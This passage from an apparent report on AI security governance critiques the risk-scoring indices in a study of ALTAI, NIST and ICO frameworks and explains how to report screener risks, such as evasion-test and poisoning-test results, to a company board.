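The Attack Vector Potential Index is supposed to measure exposure to attack. For each root cause, the researchers multiply its share of the concerns by its share of the total risk score, and then add up the results. The outcome mostly depends on how unevenly the concerns are spread among the root causes. If every concern had the same risk score, the index for ALTAI would be

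(19/28)² + (5/28)² + (4/28)² ≈ 0.51

This matches the published value, as do the results of the same calculation for NIST (0.29) and the ICO toolkit (0.30). ALTAI scores highest because 19 of its 28 concerns are about under-defined processes. Its score does not show that following ALTAI leaves a system easier to attack.

Another measure, the Root Cause Vulnerability Score, is each root cause's share of the total risk. The paper reports averages of 0.25 for NIST and the ICO toolkit and 0.33 for ALTAI. Because the shares add up to 1, their average is 1 divided by the number of root causes, whatever ratings the experts give. ALTAI's concerns fell under three root causes, and those of NIST and the ICO toolkit fell under four.

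The ratings are also uncertain. The agreement figures cover whether a passage raised a concern, not how serious it was. The four experts saw only a subset, and the researchers favored high-risk items when choosing it.

The scores therefore do not support the comparison between the documents. The broader conclusion that compliance does not guarantee security is still sensible, and readers can judge it by reading the vague passages. But Madhavan and colleagues did not test whether organisations that follow these documents resist more attacks than similar organisations that don't, so they cannot say how much compliance improves security.

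#### The case for leaving the method open

Much of what the audit counts as a defect is deliberate, like the omissions in the NIST taxonomy. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) describes the NIST framework as "agnostic as to use case and sector". *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* similarly states that the framework's focus on outcomes lets organisations choose controls and evidence to suit their own risks. Madhavan and colleagues themselves say they are not accusing the frameworks of failing at their original purposes.

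*CORTEX* (2025), which proposes its own scoring method, criticizes the AI Act for sorting uses into risk tiers without ranking technical vulnerabilities, and the NIST framework for having no formal way to quantify risk. In July 2026, *AI Security Priorities* (2026) still listed security standards as work to be done, including defining adequate protection for each component.

When the method is left open, the organisation also sets its own pass mark. The employer allowed at most 10 of 100 evasion attempts with visible keywords to succeed. If it had allowed 90, it could have completed the same forms and still passed. An auditor should therefore ask why the employer chose the threshold, who approved it and whether it has changed since the first result.

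### Reporting to a board

Directors have to decide whether to keep using the screener, what to spend on it and which risks to accept. They do not need the whole register for this. One page with a few figures is enough, as long as each could change a decision:

| Figure | Example for the screener | Decision it informs |
|---|---|---|
| Risks above the company's limit | One: the vendor has sent no evidence about model poisoning | Whether to press the vendor, replace it or accept the risk |
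| Latest test of the current version, with its upper bound | Keyword attacks: 4 of 100 worked, bound 9%; poisoning: none of 5 worked, bound 45% | Whether to pay for more tests or stop retraining the model |
| Expired acceptances | One, two weeks overdue | Whether to renew it or suspend the screener |
| Time to withdraw a bad version and find the applicants it affected | Two days and three weeks, in a rehearsal | Whether to pay for better logs |
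| Wrongly rejected applicants, by group | 6 of 100 without an employment gap, 15 of 100 with one | Whether to change or withdraw the model |

Estimating the expected loss in dollars may also help, if the board sees the full range (for poisoning, $25,000 to $250,000 a year) and not just the midpoint.

The percentage of techniques mapped can mislead a board. The employer could have reported 100% for the predictive attacks in the NIST taxonomy as soon as it had put eight on the register and written down why it dropped the other seven, before it had chosen a control or run a test. The percentage can also fall when the system has not changed. An organisation that had mapped 60 ATLAS techniques would have covered 91% of the catalogue in September 2025 and 71% in February 2026, because the catalogue grew from 66 techniques to 84.

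A total risk score has a similar weakness, as the KServe results showed. A count of blocked attacks is hard to interpret without the number that got through, which the company may not know. Schneier, in *On AI Security*, recommends a report that warns against treating a good benchmark result as proof of security, because security depends on the whole system. Even if the vendor's model does well on a public benchmark, the directors don't know whether one dishonest interviewer could change what it learns.
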